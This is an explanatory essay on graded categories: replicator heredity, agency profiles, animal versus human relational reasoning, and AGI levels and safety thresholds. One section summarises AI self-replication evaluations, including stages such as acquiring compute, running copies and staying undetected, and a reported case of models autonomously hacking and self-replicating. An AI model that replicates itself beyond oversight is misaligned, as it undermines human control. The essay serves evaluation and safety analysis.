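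Triviality may need more than one score. Freitas and Merkle cite Hiroki Sayama's suggestion to separate the complexity of the assembly from the share of it that the replicator does. A virus requires much more complicated assembly than Langton's loop, so it is less trivial on the first measure. It is more trivial on the second, because its host does most of the work, while the loop directs its own assembly.

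### What copies can inherit

According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann regarded crystal growth as a trivial kind of self-reproduction and was interested in systems that could also "undergo inheritable mutations". *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* adds that he knew of simpler ways to make a copy than his own design. His design has an advantage for evolution because a change to the stored description can alter both the offspring and the description it passes on.

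Langton's loop makes exact copies, so it does not meet von Neumann's criterion. In 1999, Sayama published a version of it called the evoloop, in which collisions between loops sometimes change the signals inside them. Some of the changed loops still work and pass on the change, and those that survive and copy themselves best become more common. Sayama and Nehaniv therefore use "self-replication" for making exact copies and "self-reproduction" for copying that allows heritable variation.

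Biologists also distinguish limited heredity, in which a replicator can pass on only a few variants, from unlimited heredity, in which the possible variants vastly outnumber the individuals that could ever exist. Prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, have limited heredity. They replicate by making normal copies of the same protein misfold. If the protein has two heritable shapes, it can pass on only one bit of information. Each position in DNA can hold any of four bases, or two bits, so a gene with 1,000 bases can carry up to 2,000 bits and has about 10⁶⁰² possible sequences.

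The number of bits turns this distinction into a graded measure, but it gives only an upper limit because many sequences would not produce a working organism. Heredity also needs to be separate from R in a profile, because a prion can spread quickly among normal proteins and have a high R even though its descendants have very few ways to improve. Evolution requires some copying errors, but too many destroy the information that makes offspring viable.

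### Evaluating self-replication in AI systems

People constantly copy the files of popular language models, so a model can have a high R without doing anything to cause the copying. Safety researchers are more interested in whether a model could copy itself without human help. They usually test the necessary abilities separately, so the results are a matter of degree.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, 20 evaluations of abilities that self-replication would require. On 11 of these, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 per cent, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. Models were better at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at later ones, such as setting up a copy and keeping it running. The institute cautions that the tasks are simplified and that success on them does not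 guarantee success in the real world. It also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, a finding about their tendencies rather than their abilities.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative". The reviewers judged how well each study measured the ability in question, how much of that ability it covered, and whether its findings would apply outside the laboratory. They assessed two studies of replication and rated them equally on all three criteria, but one found evidence for the ability and the other found evidence against it. Under the review's rules, such a conflict is rated "Speculative", which does not mean that replication is unlikely.

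The two studies conflict partly because they tested different things. The study with the negative result tested many separate abilities, while the one with the positive result tested fewer but more integrated scenarios. Neither showed a model replicating repeatedly without help despite realistic obstacles. The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, which were well out of date by the time it appeared. It does not assess the May 2026 result reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), in which several language models completed the whole process without human help under test conditions.

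### When one failed step stops the whole

Self-replication takes several steps, in AI systems as in animals, and failure at any one of them prevents it. A hare that avoids every fox but never finds a mate leaves no descendants. Averaging an AI system's success rates across the steps can therefore be very misleading. Suppose three systems must each complete four steps in order, and success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next.

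| System | Success rate at each stage | Average | Chance of completing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 90%, 60%, 20% | 65% | 10% |
| B | 65%, 65%, 65%, 65% | 65% | 18% |
| C | 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 75% | 0 |

System C has the highest average but can never complete the whole process. Systems A and B have the same average, but B is almost twice as likely to complete it. Multiplying the rates instead of averaging them gives the right answer here.

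In real evaluations, multiplying the stages' success rates is reliable only if each rate comes from attempts that have already passed the earlier stages. Separate tests usually start each stage from a clean set-up, so they miss small early mistakes that cause problems later. Success at different stages may also be correlated. The separate scores therefore show only that A's chance of completing the process is between 0 and 20 per cent. It is 20 per cent if the attempts that succeed at A's hardest stage also succeed at all the others, but it could be zero if they are mostly different attempts.

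The calculation also depends on whether a system can try again after failing. With five independent attempts at its last stage, A would pass that stage 67 per cent of the time and complete the whole process 33 per cent of the time. But a single failure might end the process if someone noticed it, and the UK AI Security Institute points out that a real system would have to stay undetected throughout. Some benchmark tasks may also be alternatives rather than successive steps. If either of two methods is enough and each works independently half the time, at least one works 75 per cent of the time. Converting a 60 per cent success rate across 11 evaluations into a chance of replicating therefore requires a model of how the tasks relate to each other.

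Separate scores are still useful for finding the weakest stage. Raising A's last stage from 20 to 40 per cent would double its chance of completing the process, whereas raising its first stage from 90 to 100 per cent would increase that chance by only a ninth. A test of the whole process avoids having to combine scores, but it covers only the conditions tested. It also gives zero both to a system that fails at one stage and to one that fails at all four, although the first may need only one improvement to succeed.

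## How categories survive on a graded view

Most everyday categories have no sharp boundary, and people use them without trouble. The same may be true of categories such as "agent" or "replicator" on a graded measure, even though a line between agents and everything else looks arbitrary if systems can have any amount of agency from none upwards.

The standard example is baldness. A man with no hair is bald, and one extra hair never seems to stop a bald man from being bald. Adding hairs one at a time therefore seems to prove that a man with 100,000 hairs is bald. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, and disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Timothy Williamson thinks baldness ends at an exact number of hairs, although nobody can find out which. Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, consider every acceptable way of drawing the line. A man with no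 hair is bald on all of them, a man with 100,000 hairs is bald on none, and someone who is bald on only some is a borderline case. Others say that truth comes in degrees. If each hair makes "he is bald" less true by 0.00001, a single hair hardly matters, but after 100,000 hairs the statement is completely false.

All of these solutions keep the difference between the clear cases. There can therefore be a real difference between an egg and an adult even if, as Levin argues, no moment in an embryo's development marks the start of its mind.

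A category can do without a sharp boundary, but not every vague category is worth having. Nobody needs a word for "has more than roughly 40,000 hairs", for example. A category is worth having if something supports it, such as a gap between groups of systems, a new mechanism, a distinctive profile or a practical decision.

### Clusters and empty regions

A category is easier to apply if few things fall near its edge. Solé and colleagues look for gaps between systems by placing them in "cognition spaces" instead of trying to define cognition. Each axis of a space is a feature, and each organism or machine is a point.

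| Space | Axes | What occupies it | Main empty regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems without neurons | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, amoebas, slime moulds, organoids (organ-like structures grown from cells) and small "living robots" built from animal cells | Many combinations of the three |
| Animals with neurons, and artificial agents | Agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents | Animals over a wide range of agency; machines with a lot of computation but little agency | A gap along the agency axis between most machines and living agents |
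| Pairs of a person and an AI system | The AI's complexity, the person's control through feedback, depth of exchange | Simple tools, chatbots used as collaborators, and closer partnerships | Rich conversation with a complex AI, until language models filled this region |

A region may be empty because its combinations are physically unstable, because evolution never reached them, or because engineers haven't tried them. Empty regions are not necessarily impossible, since language models occupied a previously empty part of the third space within a few years.

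The gap in agency depends heavily on the definition of agency. Solé and colleagues define it as a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with the environment so that it continues to exist as an organised whole. In their formula, V measures how far the system is from breaking down, and J is the total V it can expect over some period. Agency is how sensitive J is to the system's policy, or how much the system's behaviour affects its survival. A bacterium that stopped regulating its chemistry would soon die. A chess program can be paused, copied or restarted whatever moves it makes, so its agency in this sense is close to zero even if it plays very well. The same program would score high on maximum entropy goal-directedness because its moves are directed at winning. The second space therefore shows a gap in self-maintenance, and a robot that had to find its own charger would be partway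 across it.

Solé and colleagues also state that their spaces are not metric, so each axis is at best an ordinal scale, and a gap between systems may only reflect how the levels were numbered. Five systems at levels 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 could be renumbered 1 to 5 without changing their order, and the gap would disappear. Claims about order are safer. If every machine in a sample ranks below every animal for self-maintenance, renumbering the levels cannot change that, although adding another machine might.

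The choice of axes can also create or hide a category. For the third space, the text describes one axis as the person's control over the interaction, but the diagram's caption describes it as the person's cognitive complexity. Solé and colleagues describe a "humanbot", a person so closely tied to a chatbot that errors and delusions grow instead of being corrected, and stress that this can happen to people of high cognitive ability. An axis for control separates such a person from someone who uses the same chatbot just as much but stays in control, whereas an axis for cognitive complexity could put both at the same point.

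Clusters matter more when something holds their properties together. A school that teaches only six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds has two clusters of heights, but these reflect whom the school admits rather than two kinds of people. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are "homeostatic property clusters", sets of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Birds have feathers, beaks and wings, lay eggs and mostly fly, and common descent explains why these properties go together. No single property is required, so a penguin is a bird even though it cannot fly. The category is useful because someone who sees feathers can infer that the animal probably has most of the other properties too.

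Among living things, pursuing goals, maintaining a body and reproducing form a cluster of this sort, which natural selection helps to hold together. An AI program can pursue a goal for days without having a body or producing a successor, so the word "agent" supports fewer inferences when it covers programs as well as animals. If an unfamiliar animal seeks food, it is reasonable to infer that it also avoids injury, but an equally confident inference about a program would need separate evidence.

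### Small changes that bring new abilities

A category can also mark where a new mechanism appears. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* quotes a definition under which two species differ qualitatively if one has a mechanism the other lacks, and quantitatively if both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently.

A difference in degree can produce a difference in kind. An animal that can hold only the last three items of a sequence in memory cannot tell ABAB from CBAB, since both end in BAB. If its memory grows by a third, to four items, it can tell them apart every time.

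Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, make the strongest case that a difference of this sort separates people from all other living animals. They accept that many animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as which of two rivals is dominant, but argue that only people can reason systematically about relations between relations, using the roles things play and ignoring how they look. Preschool children, for example, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although nests and doghouses look nothing alike.

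Many experiments seem to show animals doing something similar. In a relational matching task, an animal that sees a pair of identical objects, AA, should then choose BB over CD. If it sees two different objects, EF, it should choose GH over JJ. Apes, baboons and pigeons have passed versions of this test. Penn and colleagues argue that an animal can pass by judging how varied each display looks, without any concept of sameness. Entropy can measure this variety. It is 0 bits for a display of identical icons, 1 bit for two different icons, and 4 bits for sixteen different icons.

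If this explanation is right, cutting a display from sixteen icons to two should make trials with different icons harder for an animal that judges variety, because their entropy falls from 4 bits to 1. Trials with identical icons should not become harder, because their entropy stays at 0. An experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues supports this prediction. Two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of sixteen icons. When the researchers cut the sample display to two icons, the people did as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different.

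Penn and colleagues treat other apparent successes in the same way. A chimpanzee called Sarah appeared to solve analogies about everyday objects, but nobody replicated that result, and a later study found that she solved geometric analogies by matching the number of features that changed. The evidence is necessarily weaker for the wider claim that no animal can reason about such relations, because an alternative explanation of a success shows that the test cannot establish the ability but leaves open whether the animal has it.

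The psychologist Edward Wasserman, one of several commentators who objected, pointed out that newborn babies also show no sign of reasoning about higher-order relations, and asked whether pigeons might do better with richer experience. He also found it odd to argue for a difference in kind and then describe it as a difference in the degree to which minds approximate a symbol system (one that manipulates symbols by rules, as a computer does).

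Penn and colleagues replied that they had never denied the continuum. By "discontinuity" they mean a large gap between people and all other species alive today, and they accept that the gap would disappear if every organism that had ever lived were still alive. Suddendorf, in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), goes further and attributes the apparent discontinuity to the extinction of all our closest relatives. Extinction can explain why no living species falls between people and chimpanzees, but it leaves open whether people have a mechanism that chimpanzees lack and, if so, where in the series of extinct species it appeared.

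Marc Tomlinson and Bradley Love offered a rival account of what animals do. Their computer model stores examples and compares new displays with them, gradually shifting its attention from features, such as "red", to relations, such as "redder". It reproduced the results of experiments on pigeons and human infants. Like the model, real pigeons respond to how closely a display resembles those they learned from, which entropy alone does not explain. On this account, animals and people are at different points on a continuum, with human adults shifting their attention faster and more completely. But Tomlinson and Love agree that animals might fail at complex relational reasoning, so their model narrows the dispute but does not settle it.

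A more recent theory accepts the difference in kind and explains it by a difference in degree. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that human brains can store more information and pass more of it between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They say this is enough to produce abilities as varied as language and mathematics, and they link the greater capacity to having more neurons in the cortex. In one study they cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box by watching others, but only children aged three and four learned the three-stage solution. *The prefrontal cortex* likewise finds a continuum between monkeys and people in functions such as working memory, despite the striking difference in what they achieve.

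The puzzle box result fits a theory based on capacity better than one in which animals cannot imitate at all. It is weak evidence against Penn and colleagues, because copying a sequence of movements does not require reasoning about roles. A more direct test would use a task that requires such reasoning but almost no memory. Some animals should pass if they lack only capacity, but all should fail if they lack the mechanism.

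Artificial neural networks allow more direct experiments, because researchers can control what a network learns and then alter its internal activity. Keith Holyoak, who had argued with two others for the human discontinuity, later reported with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu that language models could solve analogies without training on them. *Response* (2023) objected that their methods could not establish this ability. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) defends the finding with problems that change familiar rules, such as the order of the alphabet. Success on these problems is harder to explain as recall of the training text.

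The dispute then moved from test scores to mechanisms. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama3-70B first converts words into abstract variables, then uses the pattern among them to predict the next variable, and finally looks up the word for that variable.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated when such a mechanism appears. They trained small networks to complete a new sequence in the same pattern as an example, such as "dog cat dog" (ABA) or "dog cat cat" (ABB). To test for a mechanism that represented the pattern itself, they replaced a network's average internal activity for one pattern with its average for the other. They called the answer "flipped" if the network then gave the one the other pattern required.

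| Words in the vocabulary | Patterns in training | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

Increasing the vocabulary from 100 to 500 words led networks to solve the problem in a new way. Li and Webb examined each network when it first reached 95 per cent accuracy, so ordinary test scores could not reveal the change. It did affect results on unfamiliar tests. Some networks with a 100-word vocabulary, trained on data in which each word always played the same role, failed when the roles were reversed, while networks with larger vocabularies passed.

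However, the threshold depended on training time, since networks with small vocabularies also developed the mechanism if they were trained for long enough. The mechanism appeared even in simple networks without the attention layers that language models use, so it did not need a special design. This weakens one argument by Penn and colleagues, who thought the human ability was unlikely to arise as a by-product of a bigger or more flexible brain. But completing an ABA pattern is far easier than understanding most analogies, and Li and Webb varied the training data, whereas Penn and colleagues were writing about brains.

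### Three profiles of agency

Categories can also be regions in a profile. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency on five dimensions, most of them with a minimal and a higher level. The ratings below apply these descriptions to a thermostat, a crow and an AI agent of late 2026 that does software work.

| Dimension | Minimal level | Higher level | Thermostat | Crow | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
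| Goal-directedness | Keeps seeking some state despite disturbances | Chooses actions by the value of their expected outcomes, not by habit | Minimal | Minimal, possibly high | Minimal, possibly high |
| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour | Also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge | Minimal | High | Disputed |
| Efficacy | Acts on its surroundings under human supervision, or only in a virtual world | Acts on the physical world without help | High | High | Low in many uses |
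| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | Makes coherent plans over long periods | None | At least minimal | High in software |
| Intentionality | Has beliefs | Reflects on them as reasons for acting | None | Possible | Unclear |

Dung gives scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, as an example of minimal planning. The AI agent's autonomy is hard to rate because it learned most of what it knows but usually waits for someone to give it a task. Dung's examples of language models only produced text in reply to a prompt, whereas some models now run programs and work for hours. Intentionality is unclear because a model can write out a reason without acting on it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should measure its blocks again but didn't.

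Dung's rule for comparing overall agency gives a partial order. It ranks the crow above the thermostat, but it doesn't rank the crow and the AI agent against each other, because the agent plans further ahead, at least in software, while the crow needs no supervision to act on the physical world.

More surprisingly, a supervised AI agent and the thermostat are also unranked relative to each other. The thermostat heats a real room without help, so it rates higher on efficacy. Few people would take this as a reason to doubt that the AI agent has more agency. The result follows from Dung's definition of efficacy as freedom from human help rather than the size of a system's effects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define efficacy roughly as how much a system can affect its environment, which would put an AI agent that manages a company's computers well above a thermostat.

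Autonomy has a similar problem, since it combines starting one's own behaviour with learning. Placing a system that does only one of these on a single scale requires deciding how much each counts. Splitting autonomy into two dimensions would avoid that decision but leave more pairs of systems unranked.

The profile does not always rank systems, but it can make categories clearer. Dung suggests that anything without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent. By this test a bacterium is an agent, but a pocket calculator is not, because it does not seek or maintain any state. "Intentional agent" is a much narrower category, whose clearest members are people. Two people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may be using these two different categories, and may agree about everything the thermostat does.

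A profile can also be compared with what a job requires. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose this for awareness, by which they mean using information to guide action, with no claim about consciousness. They describe tests of a robot swarm that moved boxes. Each robot had either a box's exact location or only the quarter of the area it was in, and could either just detect its own faults or also diagnose them. The robots with the most information of both types were not the most efficient. For such a swarm, a useful category is "aware enough for this work", and a higher score on every dimension would not always improve it.

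### Lines drawn for a purpose

A dividing line can be useful even where there is no natural gap and no new mechanism appears. Alcohol impairs drivers more as they drink more, with no abrupt change in the brain at the legal limit. The limit still lets drivers know what the law allows and lets the police treat them alike. It could have been set slightly higher or lower, but a limit of zero or of ten times the present amount would have much worse results. Consequences can therefore justify a cut-off within a range of reasonable values.

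In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew lines of this sort for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They named five levels of performance above "No AI". An "Emerging" system matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They applied these levels separately to narrow and general systems, rating AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a Superhuman narrow system and the ChatGPT of the time as an Emerging general one.

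No mechanism is known to appear at the 90th percentile, but the number is useful because it compares a system with people whose work readers can picture. A general system's rating still depends on which tasks are on the list, because it has to reach its level on most of a wide range of them. Google DeepMind's later paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), moved towards profiles by proposing to test systems on ten cognitive faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and to compare each result with the distribution of human scores.

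*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, also uses ten abilities, taken from a theory of human intelligence. They include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and long-term memory storage. Each contributes up to 10 per cent of a total score, and a system counts as AGI at 100 per cent, when it matches a well-educated adult on all ten. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage.

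The cut-off does not depend on the equal weights, though these are open to the usual objection. A system reaches 100 per cent only by getting full marks on every ability, whatever the weights, as long as none is zero. The weights affect only how far a system appears to be from the cut-off. They can make that distance misleading, because a system at 90 per cent might be slightly weak everywhere or unable to remember anything new from one day to the next.

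AI companies use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels". These thresholds depend on the harm a model could enable, so a company can justify them without claiming that the model has become a different kind of thing.

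Where a precautionary line should go depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so people who agree completely about what a model can do may still draw different lines. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would be 50 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worth having when 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/51, about 2 per cent. Someone who thought the first mistake only four times as bad would add safeguards only when p was above 20 per cent.

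Companies have acted on such reasoning. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI did much the same two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology. In both cases the label recorded a decision about safeguards under uncertainty, so reading it as a measurement would overestimate what the company knew.

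Labels are least reliable near the cutoff. Suppose a model passes a test if it solves at least 50 of 100 problems. A model that solves 48 per cent of such problems in the long run will pass about 38 per cent of the time by luck, and one that solves 52 per cent will fail about 31 per cent of the time. If each takes the test once, there is about a 12 per cent chance that the weaker model passes and the stronger one fails. A model whose long-run rate is 30 per cent will almost never pass. The test can therefore separate very different models reliably, but not similar ones.

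Test conditions can also change which side of a cut-off a model falls on. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own harness than with the standard one, and would have passed an 80 per cent cut-off only with OpenAI's. A developer who wants to avoid a requirement also has a reason to choose conditions that keep the score just below the cut-off. Publishing the score, its margin of error and the test conditions with the label makes both problems easier to see. Starting to prepare safeguards at a lower score than the one that requires them also reduces reliance on a single result.
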